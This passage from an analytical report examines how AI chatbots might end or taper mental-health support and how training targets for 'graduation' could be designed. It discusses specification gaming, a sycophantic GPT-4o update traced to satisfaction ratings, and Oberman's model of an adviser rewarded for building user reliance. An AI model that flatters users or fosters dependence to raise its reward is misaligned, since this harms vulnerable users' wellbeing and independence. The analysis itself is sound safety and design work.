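In any of these cases, the chatbot can disappear or stay available with a different personality. Kelly and colleagues call the changed version "zombie AI". A therapist's client rarely faces anything similar, because a therapist's personality doesn't change overnight. An unannounced update may seem as sudden to the user as a server failure, even though the company planned it and could easily have warned them.

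Where a gradual ending is impossible, Kelly and colleagues recommend giving users a clear explanation, details of where else to find help, and a downloadable summary containing their goals, the skills they have practised and a plan in case of relapse. The researchers want these safeguards to work without a clinician, since people often turn to these tools because none is available.

One piece of their evidence is wrong. They write that abrupt discontinuation led to a return of depressive symptoms in some users in the original trial of Woebot, a scripted CBT chatbot. In that trial, reported in *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults*, Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile (2017) randomly assigned 70 students to two weeks of Woebot or to an information booklet. They measured symptoms at the start and only once more, two to three weeks later, so they could not have detected a relapse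 after Woebot stopped. Detecting one would have required a score at the end of the two weeks and another some time afterwards.

The 2017 trial found a greater fall in depression with Woebot, of about 0.44 standard deviations according to *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*, but it provides no evidence about endings. Woebot did later have a real ending when the app was withdrawn, as mentioned in *App-based conversational agents for tinnitus distress and mental health*, a trial that gave people an eight-week course of it. A survey of former users six months after the withdrawal would have been far more informative about relapse than the 2017 trial.

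### The case for keeping access open

Kelly and colleagues argue that continued access may be better than even a well-planned ending. A person in a rural area may have nothing to replace the chatbot with. Someone who has finished therapy could also keep using the chatbot, which might alert the therapist to signs of relapse. Kelly and colleagues think the therapist and client should decide together whether the client keeps using it, and should discuss this early in treatment.

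Another argument in favour of access is that one more occasional chatbot user takes hardly anything from other people, unlike a client who keeps a place with an intensive mental health team. One of the main practical reasons for ending human help therefore does not apply to occasional chatbot use.

Continued access doesn't remove the risk of dependence, and monitoring for relapse has drawbacks. The chatbot would have to spend years searching the client's messages for warning signs, and it would still miss a client who became depressed and stopped writing. Kelly and colleagues haven't tested their framework, so the case for continued access is based on reasoning and on comparisons with human therapy.

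A user can graduate from one kind of help and keep using the assistant for others. The accountant could finish working on presentations in June and keep the assistant for spreadsheets. If the panic returned, she could resume that work, as Nicholas Cummings's patients could return to therapy. She needs a way to mark when the help with presentations starts and stops.

### Partial substitutes for an episode

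Developers and clinicians could restore some parts of an episode without turning the whole assistant into a therapist:

| Substitute | What it restores | Cost in privacy | Cost in intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| An episode the user declares for one problem | Starting score, named problem, consent, expected end | A stored record that labels a health problem | Questions at the start and end |
| A review date | A moment to decide whether to continue | Very little, if the reminder is neutral | One message |
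| An opt-in follow-up | Information about life after the help | Contact details kept for months | A message about a problem the user may have left behind |
| End-of-use criteria agreed with a clinician | Some supervision and a way back to care | The clinician learns about private chats | Questions during appointments |

**A declared episode.** The accountant might tell the assistant that she wants help with presentations until the end of June. She rates her anxiety before a typical presentation at 8 out of 10 and writes down a goal of giving two presentations without consulting the assistant the night before. The assistant can then ask about presentations without prying into her sleep or her sister. Because she sets and scores the goal herself, she could make it too easy, as clients can with any personal scale. The record is also more revealing than scattered messages, because anyone who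 obtains it can see at once that she sought help for anxiety. She should be able to delete it, and she shouldn't start an episode on an account her employer can read.

On the **review date**, at the end of June, the assistant asks whether she wants to continue, change the goal or stop. The reminder can say only "your review is due", in case a colleague sees her screen. A review is so easy to add that the assistant could offer one to almost anyone who declares an episode. But the date only prompts a decision, and a user who enjoys the conversations may choose to continue every time.

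If the user agrees in March to a follow-up message in September, her reply could explain her silence. She might say that she gave two presentations on her own, that she has been avoiding them, or that she now uses another app. The message would have to go to a personal address, since she may have lost access to the original account.

People who reply will not be typical, however. Suppose 100 users agree to a follow-up, and half of them are well by September. If 60% of those who are well reply, but only 30% of those who are still anxious, the company gets 30 good reports and 15 bad ones, so two-thirds of the replies are good although only half of the users are well. Morrin suggests linking consented transcripts to health records, which could reveal hospital admissions among people who never reply. This is far more intrusive than a message, and Morrin wants strict limits on the data and who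 can see it. Health records would also miss the accountant, who can avoid presentations for years without seeing a doctor.

**End-of-use criteria.** Brenner and colleagues propose a framework for clinicians called GUIDE (gather, understand, inform, document and evaluate). Under it, if a therapist recommends a chatbot or shares one with a patient, they agree on what they hope it will achieve, how often to review it (more often when the risk is higher) and when to stop. As therapy ends, they decide whether the patient will stop using the chatbot, continue or taper off. They also decide which human support will replace it, which warning signs should bring the patient back, and what will happen to the data.

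Clinicians who follow GUIDE invite patients to talk about chatbots they have chosen themselves, but don't demand to see the conversations. This protects the patient's privacy, but the therapist has to rely on what the patient chooses to report. A patient who is embarrassed about nightly chats may never mention them. Brenner and colleagues present GUIDE as an untested proposal, and it requires a clinician, which the accountant doesn't have. When she declares her episode, she could still answer GUIDE's questions about when to stop and what should bring her back.

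## Turning ending practices into training targets

Suppose the accountant declares her episode in March, with the goal of giving two presentations without consulting the assistant the night before. A developer who wants to train a model to help people like her can't use that goal until someone decides what to measure, when to measure it and which of the assistant's replies to credit.

The table below sorts seven practices from human services by the data a developer would need and the kind of training target that might suit them. The sorting is original to this report, and nobody has tested it by training a model. A practice transfers fully if a chatbot can carry it out in conversation, partly if it also depends on facts about the user's life that the chatbot seldom learns, and not at all if another person has to act.

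| Practice | Data needed | Form of target | Transfers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals set in advance | The user's goal, a starting score, consent to store both | Rubric; the goal also defines what an outcome reward measures | Fully |
| Review | Progress so far, including attempts without the assistant | Rubric | Partly |
| Crediting the user | What the user did between conversations | Rubric | Partly |
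| Relapse plan | Early signs, first steps, whom to contact | Rubric | Fully |
| Tapering | How much help the user gets with this problem, and how she copes in the gaps | Constraint on dependence | Partly |
| Transfer | Consent, the new helper's name, and word from that helper | Rubric, for the advice only | Not at all |
| Follow-up | Unaided functioning some months later | Outcome reward | Partly |

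Goals and relapse plans transfer most easily because they are mostly questions and writing. The assistant can ask the accountant for results that a stranger could check, as goal attainment scaling requires, and keep her plan where she will find it in a bad week. "Fully" means only that the assistant can do the task. Even human therapists are uncertain whether the task helps, and they rely mostly on expert opinion here.

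Reviews and credit transfer only partly, because the assistant may never hear about the presentation that went badly.

Tapering needs more adaptation, because a therapist tapers by being available less often and the assistant is available at any hour. The assistant could instead gradually reduce how much help it gives. In March it might draft the accountant's opening lines, in April comment on lines she has drafted, and in May only ask what she plans to say.

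Transfer fails because the assistant can suggest a colleague or a clinic but can't make either take over. A developer can at least make leaving easier. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026), a study of teenagers and companion chatbots, draws on recent work that calls for notice, support during the transition, and histories that users can take with them. A portable history would spare the accountant from starting again with a therapist, but the therapist would still have to agree to see her.

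### Three ways to help the accountant

A developer's choice of target matters because different targets favour different policies, or general ways for a model to respond. The three policies below have invented scores. In March, the accountant scored 4 out of 10 for unaided functioning with presentations.

| Policy | Satisfaction (0–10) | Messages per week | Unaided functioning at follow-up (0–10) |
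|---|---|---|---|
| Soothe | 9 | 30 | 4 |
| Teach and taper | 8 | 5 | 7 |
| Dismiss early | 5 | 1 | 3 |

Under Soothe, the assistant reassures her every time she writes. She is grateful and writes more and more, but she never finds out whether she could manage alone. Under Teach and taper, it helps her practise and then gives her less help. Under Dismiss early, it tells her in the first week that she is ready and should stop asking. She stops, and her next presentation goes badly.

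If the developer rewards satisfaction, training favours Soothe. If it rewards fewer messages, on the theory that independent people write less, training favours Dismiss early. Training favours Teach and taper only if the developer rewards how well people function later, since that policy comes second on the other two measures.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that flattered users excessively. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026), a Spanish-language news report, the company explained that it had given too much weight to immediate ratings such as a thumbs-up, and that the model had drifted towards insincere support. The episode shows that training on user satisfaction can make a model flatter people, but it doesn't show that anyone became dependent.

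A developer could also combine measures. If satisfaction and later functioning count equally, Teach and taper beats Soothe by 15 to 13. Soothe wins only if satisfaction counts more than three times as much. But a company can collect satisfaction ratings from millions of conversations at almost no cost, while it has follow-up scores for hardly anyone. Satisfaction could dominate training because there is more data on it.

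### Rewarding later functioning

An outcome reward for graduation would be the user's unaided functioning at follow-up minus her unaided functioning at the start. This gives +3 for Teach and taper, 0 for Soothe and −1 for Dismiss early. Without the starting score, a model could earn high rewards just because its users were doing well when they arrived.

The difference between the two scores also includes any natural recovery. But developers, unlike most researchers who study endings, can randomly assign consenting users to different versions of a model. If natural recovery adds a point to everyone's score, the ranking of the versions stays the same.

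**Delayed credit.** If the assistant stops helping the accountant in June and the follow-up comes in September, the developer gets one number for everything the assistant wrote to her over three months. A training procedure that divides the credit equally rewards the evening of empty reassurance as much as the exercise that got her to practise aloud.

With enough users, the difference between useful exercises and others becomes visible, because useful ones turn up more often in the histories of people who do well. But the number of users needed can be very large. Suppose one kind of exercise raises later functioning by 0.1 points, while users' scores vary for other reasons with a standard deviation of 2. For a difference of 0.1 to be twice its standard error (the typical size of a chance difference), the developer would need about 3,200 users who did the exercise and 3,200 who didn't.

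By September, the company may also have replaced the model. Infobae reports that OpenAI brought GPT-6 Luna to the free version of ChatGPT on October 7, 2026, and that the updated version dates from October 29. A six-month follow-up would arrive long after such a model had been replaced. The score could still help train its successor if the developer had kept the conversations and the successor behaved similarly enough for the lessons to apply.

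A developer could instead use an earlier sign of progress, such as whether the user has tried giving a presentation without help by week six. The developer would need to check that sign against real follow-ups, because early scores can mislead, as they did in the social anxiety trial that NHS England describes.

**Missing follow-ups.** Users who are doing well probably reply more often than others, which could lead training to favour the wrong policy. Suppose 100 users get Teach and taper, and 60 who are typical of the group reply. Another 100 get Dismiss early, and only the 20 who are coping well reply. Those 20 average 8, while the other 80 average 1.75.

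| Treatment of missing scores | Teach and taper | Dismiss early |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing missing (the true averages) | 7.0 | 3.0 |
| Ignore people who didn't reply | 7.0 | 8.0 |
| Assume they stayed at 4 | 5.8 | 4.8 |
| Count them as 0 | 4.2 | 1.6 |

Ignoring the people who didn't reply makes the worst policy look like the best. Assuming they didn't change ranks the policies correctly but hides most of the harm, because the gap shrinks from 4 points to 1. Scoring them as 0 also ranks the policies correctly here, but it would penalize a policy whose users had recovered and forgotten about the app.

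A better solution is to pick a few hundred consenting users at random and have staff phone them until nearly all have answered. This is expensive, and people who consent may differ from those who refuse. Still, a small and nearly complete sample would be more trustworthy than a million replies from whoever chose to respond.

A contributor to an online forum has proposed a simpler outcome reward. Developers would collect therapy transcripts in which clients solved their problem and could "graduate", mark success as 1 or 0, and use the result to train an artificial therapist. The contributor admits that a single mark can't capture the complexity of therapy, and that therapists with severely ill patients would score worse for reasons outside their control.

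A pass mark gives a clear result in easy cases. If 6 is a pass, only Teach and taper succeeds with the accountant. But someone who rises from 1 to 5 gets the same 0 as someone who hasn't changed. The nurse with depression would also fail, although she improved as much as the postman.

Someone also has to judge whether the goals were met. Clients tend to say more often than their therapists that they were, so a model trained on clients' judgments would learn from a rather different set of successes than one trained on therapists' judgments.

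### Grading the conversations

A process rubric avoids the wait, because a grader, usually another language model, can score a conversation within minutes. For the accountant's review in June, the criteria might be:

- The assistant asks how she got on without it.
- She says in her own words what helped.
- The assistant credits something specific that she did.
- They write down her early warning signs, a first step and a person to contact.
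- They agree on how much help she wants from now on and how to resume if the anxiety returns.

The criterion about her own words matters because a rubric that covered only the assistant's side of the conversation could give full marks to a lecture, as the small study by Shafran and colleagues suggests.

All five criteria also assume that she is ready to do more alone. If she has avoided every presentation since March, the best reply is probably to find out why and change the plan, and a sensible rubric would reward that. The rubric should also give full marks to an assistant that just reads the post to the man with failing sight, because he has no graduation goal to work toward.

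Even a perfect score would show only that the assistant had done what experts recommend, not that it had helped.

Developers can also grade conversations with simulated users, using a second language model to play the accountant. They can run thousands of these overnight without risk to anyone. OpenAI lists "adversarial user simulations" among the mental health tests for its August 2026 update to GPT-5.6, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) lists them again for October. These are tests of finished models, so they don't show that the company trains on such conversations.

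When a simulated accountant reports that Thursday's presentation went well, no presentation took place, and a model wrote the report because it was plausible. A simulation can therefore test whether the assistant remembers to do less in May, but not whether doing less helped. Simulated users may also be more articulate than real ones and more willing to do their homework, which would make teaching look easier than it is.

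### Care-Conditioned Neuromodulation

Manir and Oates (2026), in *Care-Conditioned Neuromodulation for Autonomy-Preserving Supportive Dialogue Agents*, have built the nearest thing to a working version of these ideas. They want an assistant to support people without making them dependent. (The name comes from an analogy with brain chemistry, but they don't claim that the system works like a brain.)

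Their system mostly works by choosing among replies instead of retraining the model. It writes five possible replies to each message, and four small grader models score every reply for how far it:

- supports the user's own decisions (autonomy)
- risks encouraging reliance (dependency)
- applies pressure, for example through fear or guilt (coercion)
- offers help and support (supportiveness)

Each score runs from 1 to 5. The system then picks the reply with the highest utility, U:

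U = 1.00 × autonomy − 1.00 × dependency − 1.25 × coercion + 0.35 × supportiveness

A reply that scores 4, 2, 2 and 4 gets 4 − 2 − 2.5 + 1.4 = 0.9. Manir and Oates chose the weights by hand. With these weights, a reply has to be almost three points more supportive to make up for one extra point of dependency, so a supportive reply that encourages dependency should usually score lower than a less supportive one that doesn't.

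Another component uses a structured note about the user's goals, boundaries and stress to estimate how vulnerable they are. When the estimate is higher, the system generates one of its five candidates more cautiously, with less randomness in word choice.

Manir and Oates tested the system on synthetic conversations. They used templates to create 2,000 dialogues about problems such as constant reassurance-seeking and overprotective advice, then compared the systems on 200 examples they had held back. Utility rose from 0.16 for an ordinary fine-tuned model to 0.41 for the selected replies. The average scores behind the rise show where it came from:

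| Average score | Ordinary model | Selected replies | Contribution to the rise in utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 3.79 | 3.81 | 0.02 |
| Dependency | 2.33 | 2.30 | 0.03 |
| Coercion | 2.05 | 1.89 | 0.20 |
| Supportiveness | 3.62 | 3.62 | 0.00 |

About four-fifths of the improvement came from less coercive replies. That is worthwhile, but the system barely reduced dependency risk (from 2.33 to 2.30 on a five-point scale), which a graduation goal is meant to address.

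The same graders that picked the replies also scored them, so some improvement was almost guaranteed. As a check, one person compared 24 pairs of replies and preferred the system's in 14. Coin tosses would favor the system in at least 14 pairs about 27% of the time.

One of Manir and Oates's comparisons is also hard to explain. Utility was 0.41 with the cautious candidate but only about 0.03 without it, which is worse than the ordinary model. Yet the system picked that candidate in only 34 of the 200 cases. To account for the gap, those picks would have had to add more than two points each on average, so some other difference between the two runs seems more likely.

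They also trained a model directly on pairs of replies, using the utility function to pick the better reply in each pair. This comes closer to a true training target. The trained model reached a utility of 0.34, and its dependency risk was also 2.30. Training can therefore move such scores a little, at least in a very small model, but the scores reflect a grader's opinion of the replies and don't measure anyone's dependence.

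Manir and Oates also ran the ordinary model on ten real conversations between people giving and receiving emotional support. Its utility fell from 0.16 on synthetic conversations to 0.04. Ten conversations are too few to tell how large the drop is, but it is a reason for caution about relying on synthetic users. Manir and Oates write that dependency risk was notably higher in the real conversations, but by their own figures it was slightly lower, at 2.26 compared with 2.33 in the synthetic ones. They did not run the full system on real conversations.

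### Putting a limit on dependence

Manir and Oates had to decide in advance how heavily dependency should count. A constraint lets training find the weight. The developer sets a limit, c, on average dependence, and the model then becomes as helpful as it can within the limit. The training procedure subtracts a penalty, λD, from the helpfulness score and adjusts the size of the penalty as it goes:

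λ ← max(0, λ + η(D − c))

The symbols mean the following:

- D is the average dependence measured under the current policy.
- λ (lambda) is the price of dependence.
- η (eta) sets how fast the price changes.
- max(0, …) stops the price from falling below zero, which would reward dependence.

When dependence exceeds the limit, D − c is positive and the price rises. When dependence is below the limit, the price falls again.

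To apply this to the three policies, let satisfaction stand for helpfulness, and let D be the share of users who become dependent: 0.40 under Soothe, 0.10 under Teach and taper and 0.05 under Dismiss early. The limit is 0.15 and η is 10. Each policy's score is its satisfaction minus λ times its D:

| Update | λ | Soothe | Teach and taper | Better policy | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 9.00 | 8.00 | Soothe | +2.5 |
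| 2 | 2.5 | 8.00 | 7.75 | Soothe | +2.5 |
| 3 | 5.0 | 7.00 | 7.50 | Teach and taper | −0.5 |
| 4 | 4.5 | 7.20 | 7.55 | Teach and taper | −0.5 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 7.40 | 7.60 | Teach and taper | −0.5 |
| 6 | 3.5 | 7.60 | 7.65 | Teach and taper | −0.5 |
| 7 | 3.0 | 7.80 | 7.70 | Soothe | +2.5 |

Dismissing users early never scores close to the best option, because users dislike it and the reward still includes their satisfaction. This is an advantage over rewarding fewer messages, which would make early dismissal the best option.

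After update 7 the pattern repeats, with one round of Soothe for every five of Teach and taper. Average dependence over the six rounds is (0.40 + 5 × 0.10)/6 = 0.15, exactly the limit. Real training changes a model in small steps and would probably be smoother, but it could still meet the limit by making a few users very dependent and most hardly dependent at all. A developer could set a separate, stricter limit for vulnerable users. Similarly, the selection rule that Manir and Oates describe allows a level of risk in a reply that depends on how vulnerable the user seems.

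Measuring D is harder than the arithmetic. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, distinguish overreliance, such as accepting a wrong answer, from overdependence, a pattern of letting the system replace one's own judgement and learning. A grader might catch overreliance in a single conversation, but overdependence appears only over time, and confirming it requires seeing how the user copes alone. A constraint therefore needs much the same follow-up data as an outcome reward, though perhaps only from a sample of users.

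Counting messages would be easier, but it would put the man with failing sight over the limit every week. The limit should also depend on the skill at stake. Ibrahim and colleagues note that we can be fairly relaxed about calculators slowing people's mental arithmetic, since calculators are reliable, the skill is narrow and mistakes seldom matter much. They worry more about writing, judgement and emotional processing, because people use these skills everywhere and language models still make mistakes in them. By that standard, the accountant can safely forget how to write a spreadsheet formula, but she should still be able to calm herself before she speaks.

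### How reliance grows and decays

A target that looks only at today's ratings can still reward a model for making people dependent later. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, shows this with a mathematical model of a person and an adviser that can only talk. The model tracks reliance, R, which is the share of the person's behaviour that follows the advice. With the letters changed to avoid a clash with the ones above, the rule is:

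next R = (1 − d) × R + g × (1 − R)

Here d is how fast reliance fades with disuse, and g is how strongly a message builds it. Flattering or dependence-building messages have a high g, while a plain helpful answer has a g of 0. Suppose R is 0.2, d is 0.05 and the assistant sends messages with a g of 0.1. Reliance rises to 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.27 after one round. R grows more slowly as it rises, because less behaviour is left to become reliant, and it levels off at g/(g + d), or about 0.67. If the assistant goes back to plain answers, reliance falls by 5% each round.

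Oberman then supposes that approval is the adviser's reward, and that people who rely on the adviser more also rate it more highly. A message that builds reliance gets less approval now, because it is slightly less useful, but it raises the approval for every later message. Whether the adviser gains approval overall depends on how long the relationship lasts.

In Oberman's example, such a message lowers approval by 0.1 points. If the person starts with no reliance and reliance doesn't fade, the message adds 0.01 points in every later round, and each round counts 5% less than the one before. In a session of 15 rounds, these gains total about 0.097 over the 14 later rounds, less than the 0.1 points lost. In a session of 16 rounds, they total about 0.102, more than the loss. The best strategy therefore differs between 15-round and 16-round sessions, though the reward is the same.

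Those numbers don't apply to real chatbots, and Oberman offers no data on how fast people come to rely on one. But the general point is important for long-horizon assistants. A developer could test a model in short conversations, find no sign that it encourages reliance, and then train it with the same reward over months of conversations in which encouraging reliance increases the reward.

Oberman compares two safeguards. A fixed cap on influence limits how much control the person can still lose, but below the cap the adviser may still gain by building reliance. Wiping the adviser's memory often enough removes that incentive, because the adviser never benefits from the reliance it builds, but the person also loses the benefits of being remembered. Neither safeguard undoes the consequences of bad advice the person has already followed. An agreed end to the model's help with the accountant's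 presentations might work a little like a wipe, if the model's reward for that help ended too.

The model leaves out two things that matter for graduation. The first is that people's skills can weaken with disuse, which Oberman acknowledges neither safeguard would prevent. The second is that people can use advice to form a better plan of their own, as a pupil does with a teacher. The adviser in the model can only answer or build reliance, so the model has no equivalent of Teach and taper.

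### What developers aim for and what they have shown

The large AI companies have published aims that fit parts of this. In *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI says it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave "having done what you came for". It adds that spending less time in the product is often a sign that the product worked. OpenAI says it also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, and hopes that satisfied users will subscribe long term.

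These measures often agree, since a person may well return to a useful service with a new problem. But if the accountant asks for reassurance every night and gets it, she has done what she came for each time and also comes back daily, so Soothe does well on both measures. Neither shows that she is no better at presentations than she was in March.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is more direct about relationships, saying the model should not encourage "exclusive or dependency-forming relationships" with users of any age. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models treats reliance as acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. The man with failing sight would surely endorse his reliance. The woman who has ChatGPT answer her manager might also endorse hers at first, then change her mind when she has to reply to him in a meeting.

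OpenAI has also revised its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi quotes a passage against models privately deciding what someone "really" wants. The model may point out that a harder choice would serve the person's deeper commitments, but it should leave the decision to them. An assistant that quietly trained the accountant to be independent, without asking her, would seem to go against this. A graduation target fits the passage much better if it applies only to goals that users have set for themselves.

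Users can still change their minds. Suppose a user tells the assistant in April to stop drafting her opening lines, then asks for them at midnight before a presentation in June. According to thezvi, OpenAI's rule is that later instructions override earlier ones. If she only asks for the lines, the assistant should check with her first. If she says she wants them despite her earlier instruction, it should draft them. thezvi thinks users should be able to make their earlier instructions harder to undo. That would help people who know they will give in at midnight, but it could also leave her without help on a night when she badly needs it. BACP's advice to therapists supports OpenAI's rule, since it leaves the final decision to the client.

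These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, but the evidence about how the models actually behave is narrower. In October 2025 OpenAI introduced a test called Emotional Reliance, which uses a language model to check whether ChatGPT's replies break the company's rules on unhealthy emotional dependence or attachment. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that an update made with more than 170 mental health experts led to 65–80% fewer replies that fell short of the desired behaviour. That range covers conversations about mental and emotional distress in general, so it doesn't measure how much reliance fell.

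The test can catch a reply that tells a lonely user she needs nobody else. But it would probably pass the fortieth unnecessary reassurance about a presentation, because each reply is kind and accurate and looks harmless by itself.

The Astra card offers the most recent evidence that training can change such replies. OpenAI added new protections for under-18s in the later stages of Astra's training, and the model then did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on all six tests for that age group, including the one for emotional reliance. The largest gains were in other areas, such as eating disorders. The two models also differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the protections. OpenAI deliberately used difficult cases and warns that the scores don't estimate how often problems occur in ordinary use.

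Outside testers have been less impressed with OpenAI's protections for teenagers. *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Dupré, 2026) reports that Common Sense Media, a group that reviews technology for families, found that the product's promised guardrails weren't working as described. The finding is about the guardrails as a whole, not emotional reliance, but it is a good reason not to depend on companies' own tests alone.

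Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Opus 5 that the model performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on evaluations that include user wellbeing. A stable result is reassuring about safety, but it can't show that a change in training made users less dependent.

Reducing flattery may not be enough to improve support either. When OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna in late October 2026 to give shorter and less flattering replies, its score on MentalHealthBench, the company's test of mental health conversations, fell from 51.73 to 48.68. The new score has a standard error of about 1 point, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the drop. The shorter replies could explain it. Infobae also notes a complaint that OpenAI published no comparative results on flattery.

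All of these tests grade what a model writes. To show that training toward a target affects graduation, a company would have to train two versions of a model that differed only in the training target, randomly assign consenting users to them, and find out months later how those people were coping without either version.

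## How a reward for ending help can be gamed

Training a model on graduation would mean rewarding it for every user who stops needing help. Governments have tried paying people for similar results, and insurers have paid therapists in ways that reward continuing treatment. Some of those people found ways to earn the money without doing what it was meant for. AI researchers call the equivalent behavior "specification gaming", in which a model scores well on the stated target while defeating the target's purpose.

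### Fees that reward longer treatment

A therapist in private practice who charges by the session loses income whenever a client finishes, unless someone else is waiting for the slot. The evidence that this makes therapy longer is thin. *Unintended effects of reimbursement schedules in mental health care* (Douven, Remmerswaal and Mosca, 2014) mentions two American studies. In one, mental health providers who moved from a salary to a fee per visit had 18% more visits a month. In the other, salaried providers had 20 to 25% fewer visits than those still paid per visit. But providers paid per visit may have seen more clients rather than treated each one for longer, and neither figure shows whether clients needed the extra visits.

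Their own Dutch study is more informative, although it concerns a fee that rises in steps. From 2008, self-employed therapists received a flat fee that jumped when total treatment time passed 250, 800, 1,800, 3,000 or 6,000 minutes. For depression, a therapist earned €3,703 for 2,900 minutes of treatment and €6,374 for 3,000. About nine-tenths of the sector consisted of institutions with fixed budgets, which paid therapists salaries that didn't depend on these thresholds.

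Douven and colleagues compared salaried and self-employed therapists in the records of 1.4 million treatments. Among salaried therapists, treatment lengths followed a smooth curve. Among the self-employed, few treatments ended just before a threshold and many ended just after one. Douven and colleagues estimate that 11 to 13% of the self-employed therapists' treatments ran past the next threshold because of the fee, by about 200 minutes on average. This raised costs by 7 to 8%, or by 7 to 9% in the journal version (Douven, Remmerswaal and Mosca, 2015).

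Patients' needs don't explain this pattern well, because there is no medical reason for so many people to finish just after 800 minutes. Some of them may still have benefited from the extra sessions. Because payment stayed the same between thresholds, therapists also had a reason to be quick. For similar patients with depression, this incentive saved about €37 per treatment, though that saving could be due to chance, while the thresholds added €157.

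Therapists don't always prolong treatment when they need the money. Douven, Remmerswaal and Vervliet (2021), in *Payment schemes and treatment responses after a demand shock in mental health care*, found that when the number of patients fell by 20% in 2012, self-employed therapists did not make up the lost income with longer treatments. This may be because their fee rises in steps, so extra sessions earn nothing until the next threshold. But budgeted institutions made treatments 8% longer, and patients did no better, according to an earlier version of the paper, Douven, Remmerswaal and Vervliet (2019), *Treatment responses of mental health care providers after a demand shock*. Perhaps therapists with free hours filled them. A chatbot always has free hours and no queue of new clients, so it could prolong help even if the company doesn't charge by the session.

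### Paying councils to turn families around

England's Troubled Families programme paid for the opposite result. After riots in August 2011, the prime minister, David Cameron, promised to "turn around" the country's 120,000 most troubled families by 2015. National Audit Office's *The Troubled Families programme* (2016) sets out the rule. Councils could claim up to £4,000 for a family. They received part of it when they started work and the rest, up to £800 in the first year and £2,400 in the third, for results. A family counted as turned around if it met either of two tests:

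- An adult had moved off out-of-work benefits and into continuous employment, for 13 or 26 weeks depending on the benefit.
- Each child had fewer than three exclusions and less than 15% unauthorised absence over three school terms, antisocial behaviour in the family had fallen by 60% in six months, and youth offending had fallen by a third. (Only the parts relevant to that family applied.)

In England's Troubled Families programme, councils declared their own results and did not have to show that an improvement had lasted. By May 2015 they had claimed success with 116,654 of 117,910 families, or 98.9%. According to a parliamentary briefing, *The Troubled Families programme (England)*, 132 of the 152 councils had a success rate of 100%. The economist Jonathan Portes mocked the government's figures, comparing them unfavourably with North Korea's official statistics.

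The official evaluation, *National Evaluation of the Troubled Families Programme* (Day, Bryson and colleagues, 2016), used government records to compare families in the programme with similar families outside it. It found no consistent evidence of any significant effect on employment, benefits, school attendance or child welfare. Portes, one of the evaluators, had already made up his mind about the success rate, but a separate survey also found no effect on work, school attendance or antisocial behaviour. But families in the programme were more likely to say that they were managing financially and that their worst problems were behind them.

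The evaluation had poor records to work with, and about 70% of the surveyed families were probably still getting help when interviewed. Families may therefore have benefited later, though Day and colleagues would have expected some early signs of this.

Nearly every family could pass the test without the programme's help, because troubled families have good spells as well as bad ones. If a family is responsible for five antisocial incidents in one half-year and two in the next, its antisocial behaviour has fallen by 60%, even if it goes back to five afterwards. Suppose a family has a one-in-three chance of passing in any half-year without help, and each half-year is independent of the others. Over five half-years, its chance of passing at least once is 1 − (2/3)⁵, or about 87%.

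Councils could also choose which families to report. The government wanted a set number of successes and did not count failures, so a council that worked with 1,300 families and succeeded with 1,000 could report a success rate of 100% when the true figure was 77%. In rarer cases, councils that had fallen behind looked for families other services had already helped and claimed for those. HuffPost's *Claims Government 'Turned Around' Lives Of Troubled Families Misleading, MPs Say* reports that a committee of MPs found the rewards had also led to some families being rushed through.

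Little of this seems to have been fraud. Officials checked 2,367 claims and found 115 invalid, about 5%, and councils that then reviewed their own claims found another 214. Most councils followed the rule, but it paid them for any good spell, whatever the cause.

The government changed the rule for the second phase, which began in 2015. Families now had to make "significant and sustained progress" on all their problems, or an adult had to move into continuous work. Most areas required progress to last at least six months. An update to the later evaluation, *National evaluation of the Troubled Families Programme 2015 to 2020*, found a positive effect on some outcomes compared with a matched group. The second phase also included a wider range of families, so the effect can't be attributed entirely to the new rule.

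The programme, by then called Supporting Families, ended on March 31, 2025. The Department for Education's *Supporting Families* (2025) credits it with 858,179 "successful family outcomes" since 2012. This total includes the first phase, so many of the families counted would probably have improved anyway.

### Easy cases and hard cases

The Work Programme was the British government's main scheme for the long-term unemployed. The government paid outside organisations, called providers, for getting people into jobs and let the providers choose their methods. Providers paid this way can profit from "creaming" (concentrating on the people most likely to find work) and "parking" (doing very little for the rest).

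The designers anticipated this, so they sorted claimants into nine groups by the benefit they had been receiving and set different payments for different groups. Carter and Whitworth (2015), in *Creaming and Parking in Quasi-Marketised Welfare-to-Work Schemes*, report that creaming and parking remained common. Many providers thought payment by results made both practices unavoidable, according to Civil Society's *Creaming and parking are inevitable side effects of Work Programme, research suggests* (2013).

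An invented example shows why nine groups might not be enough. A provider would earn £4,000 for each of two men in the same group who found a job. The first has recent experience, and £300 of help would raise his chance of a job from 40% to 60%. The second has been ill for years, and it would take £3,000 of help to raise his chance from 5% to 25%. Each increase of 20 percentage points is worth £800 to the provider on average, so the provider would make £500 by helping the first man and lose £2,200 by helping the second. The payment for the second man would have to exceed £15,000 for the provider to profit from helping him, but it is £4,000 because he is in the same group as the first.

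It is difficult to tell how much parking went on because the payment records don't distinguish claimants the provider ignored from those it tried hard to help but couldn't.

### Recovery targets in NHS Talking Therapies

England's talking therapy service sets targets for the share of patients who finish treatment with symptom scores below its recovery thresholds. A therapist under pressure to meet these targets could stop treatment as soon as a patient has a good week.

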